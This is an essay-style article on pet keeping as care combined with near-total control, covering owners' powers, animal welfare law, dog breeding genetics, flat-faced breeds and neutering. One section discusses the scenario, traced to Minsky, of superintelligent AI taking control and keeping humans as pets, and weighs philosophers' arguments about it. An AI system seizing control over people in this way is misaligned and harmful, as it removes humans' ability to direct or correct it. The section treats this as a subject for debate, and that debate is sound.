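# Pets as a model of care combined with total control

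## What pet owners control, and the idea of humans as pets

A pet is an animal that people keep in or around the home mainly for company or pleasure. Owners feed and shelter their pets and pay for their medical care. They also decide how far a pet may roam, whether it has young and, very often, when it dies. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can justify that much power over another creature, even if the owner uses it kindly. Since 1970, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have also used this relationship to describe a possible future in which far more capable machines look after people and have the final say over their lives.

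Many vets and charities prefer "companion animal", and some authors write "guardian" instead of "owner". In *Pets, Power and Legitimacy*, the philosophers Healey and Pepper (2025) keep the word "pet" because they think it more accurately conveys who holds power over whom. They avoid "owner" because they would object to that power even if the law stopped treating animals as property.

### How many pets there are

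Healey and Pepper cite an estimate that more than half of the world's people live in a household with a pet. According to dvm360's *AVMA marks National Pet Week* (2026), the American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA) estimated that the United States had 87.3 million dogs and 76.3 million cats in 2025, with at least one pet in 58.6% of households. The number of dogs has risen steadily from 52.9 million in 1996, according to AVMA's *Chart of the month*. The country now has more dogs than children under 18, who number about 74 million. About four in five dog owners and seven in ten cat owners say they consider their animals members of the family.

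British estimates vary more. UK Pet Food's *UK Pet Population* (2026), a survey for the pet-food industry, gives 15.5 million dogs and about 13 million cats, with a pet in 62% of households. The veterinary charity PDSA (2025) estimates 11.1 million dogs and 10.5 million cats. Both organisations survey adults (8,951 for UK Pet Food and 10,975 for PDSA) and scale up the answers. UK Pet Food multiplies the share of respondents who report owning a species by the number of British households, then by the average number of animals in households that have that species.

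Sampling error cannot explain a gap of more than four million dogs, because UK Pet Food gives its margin as one per cent. The year between the two surveys does not explain it either. PDSA (2026) reports that the dog population has since fallen and that cats are again the most popular pet, whereas UK Pet Food's *Britain’s dog ownership boom* (2026) reports an increase of three million dogs in five years. The evidence supports only a broad estimate of 10 to 16 million pet dogs and 10 to 13 million pet cats in Britain.

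### What an owner decides

Feeding a pet is the clearest example of care and control combined. The owner of a dog or a hamster decides what it eats and when. A cat that hunts can find some of its own food, but most pets have no other source. dvm360 reports that the AVMA considers more than half of American dogs and cats overweight or obese, and in most cases someone fond of the animal chose its portions.

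Owners also control an animal's movement. They decide whether it lives in a cage, a tank, a house or a garden, where it sleeps, and when it goes out. Healey and Pepper note that owners also determine where and when the animal may urinate and defecate, which is so ordinary that owners rarely think of it as power. The amount of control varies a good deal by species. A cat with a flap in the back door has far more say over its day than a caged parrot, though a human fitted the flap and can lock it.

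Owners also choose their pets' company, and few pets have a say in which people or animals they live with. Dogs are highly social, but in PDSA's 2025 survey 24% of dog owners had more than one dog, so roughly three in four had only one. Whether that dog spends time with other dogs depends on walks, visits and the owner's patience.

Owners also decide whether their pets breed. The charity Cats Protection found in its 2026 survey that 79% of British pet cats were neutered. Among owners who had not neutered a cat, the most common reason, given by 18%, was that they wanted it to have kittens. When young are born, the owner or breeder decides whether the mother raises them, and for how long.

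Medical treatment depends first on the owner noticing that the pet is ill, which can be hard because pets often hide the signs until a disease is advanced. It then depends on what the owner is willing and able to pay for. The animal may struggle on the vet's table, but this does not count as a refusal. An owner can also ask a vet to kill the animal, sometimes to end its suffering and sometimes for reasons that have more to do with the household.

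Healey and Pepper describe all this as directive power, the power to control how another individual acts. Anyone who is stronger than someone else may have a little of it for a moment. They are interested in the lasting kind that comes with a social position, such as that of a police officer, a parent or a teacher, and they place the pet owner in this company. Such power commonly takes three forms:

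- **Coercive power** works through force, threats and deterrents. Cages, leads, harnesses and muzzles are its everyday tools.
- **Normative power** is the ability to change the rules that apply to someone, by imposing a duty, granting or withdrawing a permission, or passing such powers on to somebody else.
- **Educative power** directs behaviour through training and habit, until the individual acts in the desired way without any force.

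A local council exercises normative power when it makes an order banning dogs from a children's playground. An owner who enforces the ban with a lead is using coercion. Another owner has educative power over her dog because she has spent months teaching it to sit at the gate until called, so she doesn't need a lead.

Healey and Pepper call normative power over pets indirect. A police officer's order gives an adult human a new reason to act, because the adult understands what an order is. A dog doesn't know what rules a council has made, but those rules still shape its life because humans know about them and apply them to the dog.

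Educative power may affect an animal more deeply than physical restraint, but it is easier to overlook because a well-trained dog off the lead looks free. People influence an animal's character and skills, and so the kind of life it can live, by teaching it some things and never giving it the chance to learn others. A dog that never met other dogs as a puppy may be unable to enjoy their company later, even if its owner lets it mix with them freely.

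### What the law protects

British and American law treat pets as property, which people can buy, sell, give away or leave in a will. Unlike the owners of most property, pet owners also have a legal duty to look after what they own. The main British example is the Animal Welfare Act 2006, which covers England and Wales; Scotland passed its own Act in the same year. Section 9 requires anyone responsible for an animal to take "such steps as are reasonable in all the circumstances" to meet its needs to the standard of good practice. Failing to do so is a criminal offence. The Act lists five needs: a suitable environment, a suitable diet, the ability to behave normally, housing with or apart from other animals as the species requires, and protection from pain, suffering, injury and disease.

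These protections go well beyond a ban on cruelty. An owner who never hits a dog but leaves it in a filthy yard can still commit an offence. But the protections do not include liberty, so a pet has no legal claim to leave home, choose its company, refuse an operation or stay fertile. The Act also does not protect a pet's life against its owner, because section 9 expressly excludes killing an animal "in an appropriate and humane manner".

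Other laws require owners to exert more control. The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 makes it an offence to let a dog be dangerously out of control anywhere, including in the owner's home, and bans people from owning certain kinds of dog. Councils can use Public Spaces Protection Orders to keep dogs off farmland or out of play areas. An owner who let a dog go wherever it liked, out of respect for its freedom, would soon be breaking the law. Part of an owner's power is therefore a duty to other people, and there are good reasons for it, since loose dogs bite children and kill sheep.

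Some legislatures have begun to move away from treating animals simply as things. A 2021 Spanish law, in force since January 2022, changed the Civil Code to describe animals as sentient living beings. Property law now applies to animals only to the extent that it is compatible with their nature and with the laws that protect them. In a divorce, a Spanish judge deciding which spouse will care for a pet must consider the animal's welfare along with the family's interests, regardless of who legally owns it. But people in Spain still buy and own dogs, and a dog's preference about where to live counts only if a human works out what it is.

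In both Spain and Britain, other humans make and enforce every legal limit on an owner's power. Legislators write the rule, a neighbour or an inspector notices the breach, and a court decides the case. Animals cannot report breaches themselves, so protection is patchy even where the law is generous. The 2006 Acts introduced a duty of care, but the government did not monitor whether owners fulfilled it, and until PDSA began its yearly survey in 2011 nobody knew how the country's pets were faring as a whole. After fifteen years, the charity has concluded that millions of them do not have their needs properly met. Ignorance is probably part of the reason, given the finding that gives PDSA's *Over half of pet owners don’t know five animal welfare needs* (2026) its title.

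An owner answers to other people for how they treat a pet, but humans as a group answer to no one. If a parliament repealed the Animal Welfare Act, the animals could do nothing about it.

### Affection and dominance

In the 1984 book *Dominance and Affection*, the geographer Yi-Fu Tuan rejected the idea that an owner's affection makes their control over a pet matter less. On Tuan's account, dominance produces a victim when there is no affection and a pet when there is. A 1984 Kirkus review of the book quotes Tuan's definition of a pet as "a diminished being, whether in the figurative or literal sense", one that serves its possessor's vanity and pleasure more than any essential need.

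That definition covers much more than dogs and cats. Tuan included potted plants and ornamental gardens, zoo animals, slaves, court dwarfs and fools, castrati (singers castrated as boys to preserve their high voices), women without legal independence, and children whose parents treat them as toys. In each case somebody with power reshapes a living thing for their own pleasure, as a gardener does when clipping a hedge into the shape of a peacock, and is often fond of the result.

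Kirkus Reviews admired the learning in Tuan's book but thought it "doubtless too reductively" argued, because it treats nearly every use of power as egocentric. The complaint is fair, because if a pet by definition serves its owner's vanity and pleasure, no example of unselfish care could count against the theory. Plenty of owners get up at night to nurse an incontinent old dog, which does not obviously serve their vanity. A more modest version of Tuan's claim still holds. Affection does not remove an owner's power and is often the reason for using it, as when an anxious owner keeps her cat indoors because she loves it.

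Nearly twenty years later, cultural critics were still describing companion animals as compromised, even degraded, because humans control them. Julie Ann Smith thought the choice between freedom and dominance was too crude to describe life in a shared home. She proposed a "performance ethic", which asks people to be slow to claim they know what an animal means or wants, while dramatically relaxing their control over it within the human setting. Her model was the House Rabbit Society, an American rescue organisation that encourages people to keep rabbits indoors as members of the household.

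The two halves of the proposal support each other. An owner who admits to not knowing whether a rabbit likes its hutch has to let the rabbit out and watch what it does, which an owner who feels sure has no reason to do. This improves on much ordinary pet keeping, and it shows that control over an animal comes in degrees, a point that is easy to miss in Tuan's sweeping definition. Smith's ethic governs how people should use their power over a pet, but they keep that power. The rabbit can roam the living room only because a human allows it, the front door stays shut, and the Society itself urges owners to neuter their rabbits.

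### Humans as pets

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, on what would happen once computers got control. He said humans might never get it back and would survive only if the machines allowed it: "If we’re lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Sparrow (2023) starts from this remark to argue that even the lucky outcome would be a disaster.

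Others have found the prospect attractive. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, said in 2015 that he wanted to "be the family pet and be taken care of all the time". Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, quotes this as an example of someone embracing what Minsky had presented as the best humans could hope for. The appeal is easy to understand, because a well-kept dog is looked after without having to pay rent or keep a job.

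In *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a public lecture at Gresham College in London, the computer scientist Matt Jones (2026) introduces the idea of humans as pets through two real dogs, Molly and Pippa. They eat good food without hunting for it, get excellent healthcare without paying, and have toys, affection and a secure place in the household. In Jones's account of domestication, their wolf ancestors lingered near human campfires for the warmth and the scraps. Nobody forced them to, and over many generations a new relationship formed. He then asks where the campfires of AI are and who is already sitting beside them.

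Minsky had imagined computers that take control and then decide what to do with the humans. In Jones's version, people give up control gradually because each step is comfortable, and the process can begin without a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain). His main example is technology for old age. Sensors in the home follow an older person's movements, detect falls, infer daily routines and trigger help when something looks wrong. Jones concedes that families and many of the people being monitored are glad of these systems. But the systems also define what counts as normal and healthy behaviour. In a project at Swansea University, his team instead gave the data back to the older residents as heatmaps, physical objects and AI-generated stories, so that they could interpret their own lives. Jones calls the general aim "re-wilding", by which he means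 fewer interventions and more room for people to make inefficient or unpredictable choices. He also compares several possible human futures to the lives of different pets, from cats to fish.

The sensors are a useful warning, but they fall well short of Minsky's scenario. A pensioner who can unplug the device, complain to the company, or vote for a government that will regulate it is not a pet. The comparison would be apt if the pensioner lost those options and no other party remained strong enough to restrain the keeper. Some wolves chose to live with humans, if Jones's account is right, but today's dogs inherited that arrangement and cannot leave it.

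Minsky's remark combines two questions. One is whether a powerful AI would treat humans as pets. That depends on its goals, on whether humans could be of any interest to it, and on whether they could stop it from taking control. Pet ownership is only limited evidence on this question. It shows that lasting affection and near-total power can coexist in hundreds of millions of homes, but people keep dogs for human reasons, and an AI might have no similar reasons.

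The other question is whether being kept would be bad for humans even if the AI treated them kindly. Sparrow concentrates on this question and assumes, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence is a genuine prospect. Pets are better evidence here, because vets and researchers can observe how an owner's choices affect an animal. But a human life might contain things that a dog's life never did, and nobody can learn from a dog what losing those things would be like.

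Luck uses an analogy to explain why the second question is worth answering even while the first remains open. People board aeroplanes, although the worst outcome is that everyone dies, because the best outcome, a safe arrival, is good and they know the odds. If the best outcome were a hijacking in which everyone was released after several traumatic days, people would refuse to board whatever the odds. Similarly, if life as a pet is the best that superintelligence could bring, and that life would be bad, that is reason enough not to build it, whatever the odds, provided the alternatives are not worse still. If that life would be good, as Wozniak supposed, the odds matter a great deal.

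The weak point is the first "if". Minsky gave no argument that life as a pet was the best humans could hope for, and many people who work on AI safety are aiming for something better, such as machines that stay under human direction or reliably do what humans want. A traveller who can also hope for a third outcome, an ordinary landing, needs to know the odds again.

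## Breeding animals to suit their owners

People make some of the most far-reaching decisions about a pet before it is born. By choosing its parents, breeders determine roughly how large it will grow, what shape its skull will have and which diseases it is likely to get. An owner can let a confined dog out, but nobody can breed a longer snout into a pug that is already grown. If an AI ever bred people, the body shapes it chose for them would be just as permanent.

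### From a buyer's taste to a breed

The process starts with what buyers like. Suppose they like dogs with short faces. A breed club writes that preference into a breed standard, which describes the ideal animal, and show judges give prizes to the dogs that come closest to it. Other breeders then want the winners as parents, and a champion male may father many litters. His puppies sell well, some of them become the next champions, and faces across the whole breed get a little shorter.

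The last step is to close the pedigree. The kennel club that keeps a breed's register accepts a puppy only if both its parents were on the register. *Longevity of companion dog breeds* (McMillan, Bielby and colleagues, 2024) calls this the breed barrier rule. The rule keeps a breed recognisable, but it also keeps new genes out. *The effect of inbreeding, body size and morphology on health* (Bannasch, Famula and colleagues, 2021) dates most modern dog breeds to the last 200 years and closed registers to the last 100.

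Geneticists predict how fast a trait will change with the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is a trait's average among the animals breeders choose as parents minus its average in the whole population. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences parents reliably pass on. R, the response, is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

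If a breed's muzzles average 0.40 of skull length and breeders choose parents that average 0.34, S is 0.34 − 0.40 = −0.06. With a heritability of 0.5, R is 0.5 × −0.06 = −0.03, so the next generation will average 0.37. The puppies inherit only half of their parents' difference from the breed average because some of those parents had short muzzles for reasons they could not pass on, such as the conditions they grew up in. If breeders keep choosing just as strictly and the heritability holds, the average drops below 0.30 in four generations, or about eight years with a new generation every two years.

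Breeding can make dogs unhealthy even if nobody wants that. When breeders select for a shorter muzzle, they also narrow the airway if the two traits are linked.

### What a closed pedigree does

A closed register also forces breeders to mate related animals. Geneticists measure the result with the inbreeding coefficient, F. An animal inherits one copy of each gene from each parent, and F is the probability that both copies of a gene descend from the same copy in a common ancestor of the parents.

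When a father is mated with his daughter, she already carries one copy of each gene from him and has a one in two chance of passing that copy to her puppy. The father has a one in two chance of passing on the same copy, so the chance that the puppy gets it from both parents is 0.25. The figure is also 0.25 for the puppies of full siblings, 0.125 for those of half-siblings and 0.0625 for those of first cousins. Inbreeding matters because many harmful gene variants do damage only in an animal that has two copies, and relatives are likely to carry the same ones.

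Bannasch and colleagues estimated inbreeding from the DNA of 49,378 dogs in 227 breeds. The average was 0.249, almost exactly the figure for the offspring of a father and daughter, and only 12 breeds were below 0.10. The average is high because each breed descends from a few founders, not because breeders routinely mate fathers with daughters. Two dogs with no common grandparent may still share dozens of more distant ancestors. Pedigree records tend to underestimate inbreeding, and coefficients calculated from incomplete records can be five to ten times too low.

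To study the effect on health, Bannasch and colleagues used records for 162 of the breeds from Agria, a pet insurer whose customers are mostly in Sweden. Breeds with an F below 0.125 needed about 1% more veterinary care than mixed-breed dogs. Those between 0.125 and 0.25 needed 22% more, and those above 0.25 needed 29% more.

Those raw comparisons exaggerate the effect, because inbred breeds may also be larger or flatter in the face. When the researchers left out flat-faced breeds and adjusted for body weight, their model predicted that a 30 kg dog with an F of 0.40 would need only 10% more care than one with no inbreeding. Size had a larger effect, with a 60 kg dog needing 37% more care than a 5 kg dog at the same level of inbreeding. Some breeds did not fit the pattern. Border terriers, basenjis and collies are highly inbred but healthy, perhaps because their worst gene variants have already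 died out, while Pomeranians are less inbred and often ill.

The measured harm from inbreeding is real but fairly modest. The study may underestimate it, because it compared breed averages and hardly any breeds with low inbreeding remain for comparison. In experiments on mice, an inbreeding coefficient (F) of 0.25 cut overall fitness by 57%, though the mice became inbred much faster than dogs did, which probably increased the harm.

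### Infant-like faces

Some of the tastes that drive breeding may come from the way humans respond to babies. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that features such as a large forehead, large eyes set low in the face and bulging cheeks, which he called the "baby schema", arouse tenderness and a wish to care in adults. Flat-faced dogs have all of these features, as Packer, O'Neill and colleagues point out in *Great expectations, inconvenient truths, and the paradoxes of the dog-owner relationship* (2019). Experiments have found that people prefer dogs, cats and even teddy bears with more infantile faces.

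Waller and colleagues (2013) looked for the same preference in people's choices at animal shelters. They filmed 27 dogs and counted how often each raised its inner eyebrows, a movement that makes the eyes look bigger and resembles a sad human expression. The dogs that did it more often found homes sooner. Kaminski and colleagues (2019) then dissected six dogs and four wolves. The dogs had a distinct muscle for raising the inner eyebrow, whereas the wolves had at most a few scattered fibres. Kaminski's team concluded that humans had probably favoured expressive eyebrows during domestication, perhaps without knowing it.

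The shelter result is suggestive, but a dog that raises its eyebrows may be appealing in other ways. The anatomical argument has weakened since 2019, because anatomists have found a similar muscle in coyotes, which nobody has bred to please people. Wolves may have lost the muscle. The evidence on flat faces does not depend on this, since breeders chose flat faces deliberately and wrote them into the breed standards. Breeding for company has probably changed dogs' behaviour too, including how soon they turn to a human when they can't solve a problem.

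### Flat-faced dogs

Vets call flat-faced dogs brachycephalic, meaning short-headed. Pugs, bulldogs and French bulldogs are the most familiar examples. *Impact of an Educational Intervention on Public Perception of Health Problems* notes that there is no definitive list of these breeds because researchers measure skulls in different ways.

*Italians Can Resist Everything, Except Flat-Faced Dogs!* describes how a genetic mutation shortens a dog's face and the base of its skull without shrinking the tongue, tonsils and soft palate in proportion. The dog has to pull air past too much tissue in too little space. The air meets more resistance and becomes turbulent, and the soft palate and larynx swell, which narrows the passage further. In the worst cases the larynx collapses. Vets call the condition brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome, or BOAS.

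Because dogs cool themselves mainly by panting, an obstructed airway also makes hot weather dangerous. Some affected dogs sleep sitting up, or with a toy in their mouth, which helps hold the airway open. These dogs' prominent eyes also get scratched, their folds of skin become infected, and puppies with large heads have trouble passing through their mothers' narrow hips.

Much of the British evidence comes from VetCompass, a Royal Veterinary College research programme that collects anonymous patient records from vets. When Packer and colleagues wrote, it held data on nearly 10 million animals from more than a fifth of the country's practices. In a VetCompass study of dogs in England, 22% of those from extremely flat-faced breeds had upper airway disease. Corneal ulcers were the second most common disorder in pugs, affecting 8.7%. Among bulldogs, 7.8% had a skin-fold infection recorded in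 a single year. The Swedish insurance records also show that the typical flat-faced breed needed about 21% more veterinary care than the typical breed with a longer face, even though flat-faced breeds are smaller and small dogs are usually healthier.

French bulldogs have become more popular despite this. O'Neill, Baral and colleagues (2018) found in *Demography and disorders of the French Bulldog population under primary veterinary care* that the breed made up 0.02% of the puppies born in 2003 in the VetCompass records and 1.46% of those born in 2013. *Owner Awareness, Motivation and Ethical Considerations in the Choice of Brachycephalic Breeds* reports that it has been the American Kennel Club's most registered breed every year since 2022, after thirty years in which the Labrador retriever came first.

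### How long French bulldogs live

Two large British studies differ widely on how long French bulldogs live. In *Life tables of annual life expectancy and mortality for companion dogs*, Teng, Brodbelt and colleagues (2022) estimated the breed's life expectancy at birth at 4.53 years, the lowest of 18 breeds, compared with 11.23 years for all dogs. McMillan and colleagues (2024) put the breed's median survival at 9.8 years.

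The gap exists mainly because Teng and colleagues counted only dogs that had died. Their figure is the average age at death of about 230 French bulldogs that died between January 2016 and July 2020. This method works well for a breed whose numbers are steady, but it gives very inaccurate results for one whose numbers are growing quickly.

Suppose that in an invented breed, one puppy in ten dies at the age of two and the other nine die at twelve. If the same number are born each year, the average age at death is 11. Now suppose breeders go from producing 100 puppies a year to 1,000. For a while, the dogs dying at two come from a generation of 1,000, and those dying at twelve come from an older generation of 100. In one year 100 dogs die at two and 90 die at twelve, so the average age at death falls to 6.7, even though each puppy is as likely to reach twelve as before.

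Kennel Club registrations of French bulldogs rose from 2,771 in 2011 to 39,266 in 2020. Teng and colleagues note this rise and warn that their sample was small and probably biased towards young dogs. Newspapers that repeat their life expectancy figure of four and a half years usually leave out the warning.

McMillan and colleagues had records of 584,734 dogs from 18 sources, and about half the dogs were still alive. For each age, they calculated the share of dogs still under observation that died at that age, then combined these shares into a survival curve. A dog still alive at six therefore counts as having lived to at least six. The median is the age by which half the dogs have died, according to the curve.

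This is the better method for a growing breed, though 9.8 years may be slightly too high because the researchers assumed a dog was alive unless someone had reported its death. Owners do not always tell an insurer or a kennel club. Other countries' figures mostly fall in between. A survey of 574 dogs, *Health status and disease prevalences in French bulldogs in Germany*, gives a median of 8.3 years and cites 7.7 for Switzerland. *Investigating the Life Expectancy at Birth of Companion Dogs in Portugal* gives 6.29, the lowest of the 20 most common foreign breeds there.

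A French bulldog probably lives for eight to ten years, about twice the notorious figure. This is still short, since the median for all dogs in McMillan and colleagues' data was 12.5 years and small dogs usually live longer than large ones. Flat-faced breeds had a median of 11.2 years, compared with 12.8 for breeds with medium-length faces.

### Owners who do not see the illness

Even loving owners have to notice that their dog is struggling to breathe before they will stop buying the breed for that reason. Packer and colleagues tested whether owners notice in a 2017 online survey of 2,168 people who owned a pug, a bulldog or a French bulldog. The researchers asked detailed questions about the dog's behaviour, such as how often it snored or laboured for breath, and turned the answers into a breathing score out of 40. In earlier research, a score of 8 or more had been associated with significant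 airway obstruction. They also asked owners directly whether their dog had a breathing problem.

Owners' answers to the detailed questions indicated that 39.1% of the dogs had a significant obstruction, but only 17.9% of owners thought their dog had a breathing problem. Even if all of those owners had affected dogs, more than half of the affected dogs belonged to people who did not think their dog had a breathing problem.

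Owners were just as optimistic about their dogs' general health. Although the dogs' median age was only about two, one in five had already had surgery for a problem related to its body shape, most often to widen the nostrils or correct the eyelids. Yet 70.9% of owners rated their dog's health as very good or the best possible. Most (63.1%) thought their dog was healthier than average for its breed, and only 6.8% thought it was less healthy.

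These owners scored above 4 out of 5 on a scale of emotional closeness to their dogs, higher than owners in other recent studies. Packer and colleagues think many owners have come to see noisy breathing as normal for the breed, and so not as a problem. Owners may also find it painful to admit that a dog they love is ill because of the features that attracted them to it. Some may not recognize the signs of illness. A dog that has trouble breathing may sleep with a toy in its mouth to keep its airway open, and an owner who doesn't know this may find it sweet.

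The survey has limits. The researchers recruited owners through breed forums and social media, nearly nine in ten were women, and no vet examined the dogs. People with sick dogs may have been keener to take part, which would make the breeds look less healthy than they are. But that would not explain why the same people gave such different answers about the same dog. The survey shows only that strong affection does not guarantee that an owner will see harm, at least when the harm is there from the start and every other dog of the breed has it too. It did not find that the most devoted owners were the worst judges.

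This matters for any system that relies on caring owners to protect their animals. An owner who thinks their dog is well will not take it to a vet, and will probably buy another of the same breed. In a Danish study that Packer and colleagues cite, nearly a third of French bulldog owners planned to get the same breed again.

### What breeders can say in reply

Breeders have a better case than the worst examples suggest. The most useful evidence for them comes from McMillan and colleagues, who found that purebred dogs had a median survival of 12.7 years, compared with 12.0 for crossbreeds. Of the 155 breeds in the study, 47.1% outlived crossbreeds and 25.8% died younger. These figures do not support the common belief that mongrels are much healthier.

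These findings do not prove that pedigree breeding is good for dogs either. Owners of purebred dogs are more willing to pay for extensive treatment, and the crossbreeds in the study ranged from mongrels of unknown ancestry to first-generation crosses of two pure breeds. Still, the border terrier is hard to reconcile with a condemnation of pedigree breeding as a whole, because it is highly inbred but needs little veterinary care and has a median survival of 14.2 years.

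Breeders also argue that the law should not target careful members of breed clubs, who test their dogs. The worst conditions are found on commercial puppy farms that sell to impulsive buyers, and buyers might turn to these farms if the law drove careful breeders out. This worry is reasonable, but careful breeders also produce puppies with faces too short for them to breathe properly.

Health testing works best for diseases caused by a single recessive gene, where only dogs with two faulty copies fall ill. If two carriers mate, a quarter of their puppies will be affected on average. If a DNA test identifies the carriers, a breeder can mate each of them with a clear dog and have no affected puppies, without losing the carriers' other genes. Lewis and Mellersh (2019) followed eight such mutations in British pedigree dogs and found that most became much rarer in the decade after a test went on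 sale.

BOAS has no such simple test, because it depends on the shape of the whole head. Since 2019 the UK Kennel Club and the University of Cambridge have offered a practical breathing test. A vet listens to the dog's breathing before and after three minutes of brisk trotting and grades it from 0, for no signs, to 3, for severe disease. Breeders should not use dogs with a grade of 3. The breeder's equation applies here too, so choosing parents that breathe well should improve the next generation, provided enough breeders take part. But selection depends on genetic differences, and decades of inbreeding have removed many of them, so a breed with hardly any long-muzzled dogs will regain a longer muzzle slowly.

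Outcrossing, which means mating with a dog of another breed, brings back the lost differences. The best-known success is in Dalmatians. Every purebred Dalmatian had two copies of a faulty gene that raises uric acid and can cause bladder stones, so breeding Dalmatians with each other could not remove it. In 1973 the American geneticist Robert Schaible mated a Dalmatian with a pointer, then mated the puppies that had the healthy gene, and later their descendants, with Dalmatians. Each generation halved the pointer's contribution, which fell to about one part in 2,000 after ten rounds. By then the dogs looked like Dalmatians and had normal uric acid, but the American Kennel Club did not accept them permanently until 2011.

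An outcross of this kind cures one disease but does little to reduce overall inbreeding, because the repeated matings back to the breed remove almost all of the outside animal's other DNA. Bannasch and colleagues similarly advise breeders to check whether an outcross will add diversity. They also note that the few breeds with low inbreeding, such as the Danish-Swedish farmdog and the recently crossed barbet, still produce puppies of a consistent type.

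Flat-faced breeds are a harder case. Breeders can remove the Dalmatian's faulty gene without losing its spots, but a pug with a muzzle long enough for easy breathing no longer looks like the dog its buyers wanted. Testing and outcrossing can make flat-faced dogs healthier, but past a certain point only by making their faces less flat.

### What the law now forbids

The Netherlands has gone furthest in setting measurable limits on such breeding. Since 2014, Dutch law has prohibited breeding that harms the parents or their young, and in 2019 the government set limits for short-muzzled dogs. It aims for a muzzle at least half as long as the skull and forbids breeding from a dog whose ratio of muzzle to skull length is below 0.3. The imaginary breed that began at 0.40 would fall below that limit in its fourth generation.

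In Norway, an animal protection society sued the national kennel club, two breed clubs and several breeders, arguing that breeding Cavalier King Charles spaniels and English bulldogs broke the Animal Welfare Act. A court in Oslo agreed about both breeds in 2022. Later that year, an appeal court cleared the breeding of bulldogs but not of cavaliers, which are prone to heart disease and to a skull too small for the brain. In October 2023 the Supreme Court confirmed that breeding cavaliers was unlawful, but did not rule out a serious programme of crossing them with other breeds. The ruling did not affect people who already owned a cavalier.

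The European Union now also has common rules, set out in the European Parliament and Council's *On the welfare of dogs and cats and their traceability* (2026). The regulation came into force on 30 August 2026. According to Euractiv's *Die erste EU-Verordnung zum Wohlergehen von Hunden und Katzen tritt in Kraft* (2026), most of it applies from 31 August 2028, but some duties don't apply until 2041.

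Article 8 of the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026) sets rules for anyone who keeps dogs or cats to breed them for the market, even if they produce only one or two litters a year. Breeders must minimise the risk of harmful genes. They may not breed from an animal with "excessive conformational traits", meaning exaggerated physical features, that bring a high risk of harm to it or its young. If they are in doubt, a vet or a qualified person working under one must assess the animal first. They may not mate parents with offspring, siblings or half-siblings with each other, or grandparents with grandchildren, unless the authorities approve it to save a local breed with few members.

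The regulation also deals with the demand for extreme looks. *European law on the welfare of dogs and cats and their traceability*, a brochure from the Federation of Veterinarians of Europe, explains that animals with excessive traits are banned from shows. If the ban works, the most exaggerated dogs will no longer win prizes, and breeders will have less reason to produce them.

The ban on close matings will achieve less than it seems to. It still allows an uncle to mate with his niece, which gives their offspring an inbreeding coefficient of 0.125, the same as for half-siblings. More importantly, the average breed already has a coefficient of 0.249 because of matings long ago. Breeders will still be free to mate two French bulldogs with no recent common ancestor, and the puppies will still be highly inbred. Article 8 does not require breeders to open a closed register.

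The rule on exaggerated bodies could change much more, depending on where the limit is set. The European Commission has until 30 June 2030 to define excessive traits and until 30 June 2036 to define the harmful genes. It must take into account both scientific advice from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and the social and economic effects. Gavinelli (2026) presented a timetable in which the Commission asks EFSA for advice on body shape in 2026 and on genes more than five years after the regulation takes effect. A limit like the Dutch one would bar a large share of today's pugs and French bulldogs from breeding, while a looser one might exclude only dogs with severe breathing problems.

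Member states may keep their own stricter rules in the meantime, but they may not use them to block dogs that breeders elsewhere in the Union have kept under laxer rules. So a Dutch family that wants a puppy with a flatter face than Dutch breeders are allowed to produce can still buy one from another member state.

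## Neutering, confinement and training

Unlike breeders, owners can reverse most of their decisions about a pet. Surgical neutering is an exception, and in many countries vets perform it before the animal has finished growing.

### What neutering removes

A vet castrates a male dog or cat by removing both testicles, and usually spays a female by removing the womb and both ovaries. The animal can no longer breed and loses its main supply of sex hormones. Besides driving mating, these hormones help stop the long bones growing at the right time, and they affect appetite and activity. For the rest of the animal's life, the pituitary gland at the base of the brain releases very high levels of luteinising hormone, which normally stimulates the testicles or ovaries.

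Vets can prevent litters without stopping an animal's sex hormones, either by giving a male a vasectomy or by removing a female's womb but leaving her ovaries. Hart, Thigpen and colleagues (2024), in *Assisting decision-making on age of neutering for German Short/Wirehaired Pointer, Mastiff, Newfoundland*, note that vets perform these operations far less often than standard neutering. So preventing unwanted puppies can't be the only reason vets usually remove the testicles or ovaries. Habit probably plays a part, but owners and vets also want some of the hormonal effects, or at least don't mind them.

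Some of those effects are good for the animal. A castrated dog cannot get testicular cancer, and a bitch without a womb cannot get pyometra, a dangerous womb infection. The largest benefit vets claim is a lower risk of mammary tumours, the canine equivalent of breast cancer. Science Norway's *Should dogs be neutered?* quotes a Norwegian veterinary school pamphlet according to which one bitch in four develops malignant mammary tumours, and spaying before the second heat greatly reduces the risk. The rate in Californian hospital records is much lower, typically under 6% of unspayed bitches, but most of those dogs made their last recorded visit well before ten, the age at which vets usually diagnose the disease.

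Owners have their own practical reasons for neutering dogs. A bitch in heat can bleed on the carpet and attract males from the neighbourhood, and an intact male may roam, fight or mount visitors. In research by Hart and Eckstein that Science Norway describes, neutering reduced mounting by nearly 70% and fighting by more than 60%, but made no difference to territorial aggression. The researchers did not account for owners treating their dogs differently after the operation. Gry Løberg, a Norwegian behaviour consultant, warns that a frightened dog may become more aggressive after losing its testosterone. Owner surveys also found more fear and aggression in dogs with less lifetime exposure to sex hormones, but people often neuter dogs that are already difficult, which would produce the same pattern.

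An owner's convenience and an animal's welfare are hard to separate here, because a dog that its owner cannot stand may lose its home. Norwegian law is strict about surgery on healthy animals, but Farstad explains in *Canine neutering* that a vet may consider castration if it would improve a dog's behaviour enough for it to stay in the household. The operation then serves the dog's interests, but only because its home depends on what the people there will tolerate.

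### Joints and cancers, breed by breed

Until recently, most studies of neutering and disease grouped all dogs together, so they were of little use to the owner of a particular dog. In *Assisting Decision-Making on Age of Neutering for 35 Breeds of Dogs* (2020), Hart, Hart and colleagues used about 15 years of records from the veterinary hospital of the University of California, Davis, to examine each breed and sex separately. They compared intact dogs with dogs neutered before six months, at 6 to 11 months, at one year, and between two and eight years. They looked for three joint disorders (hip dysplasia, elbow dysplasia and a torn knee ligament) and four cancers (lymphoma, mast cell tumours, haemangiosarcoma and osteosarcoma). The 2024 study added five large breeds.

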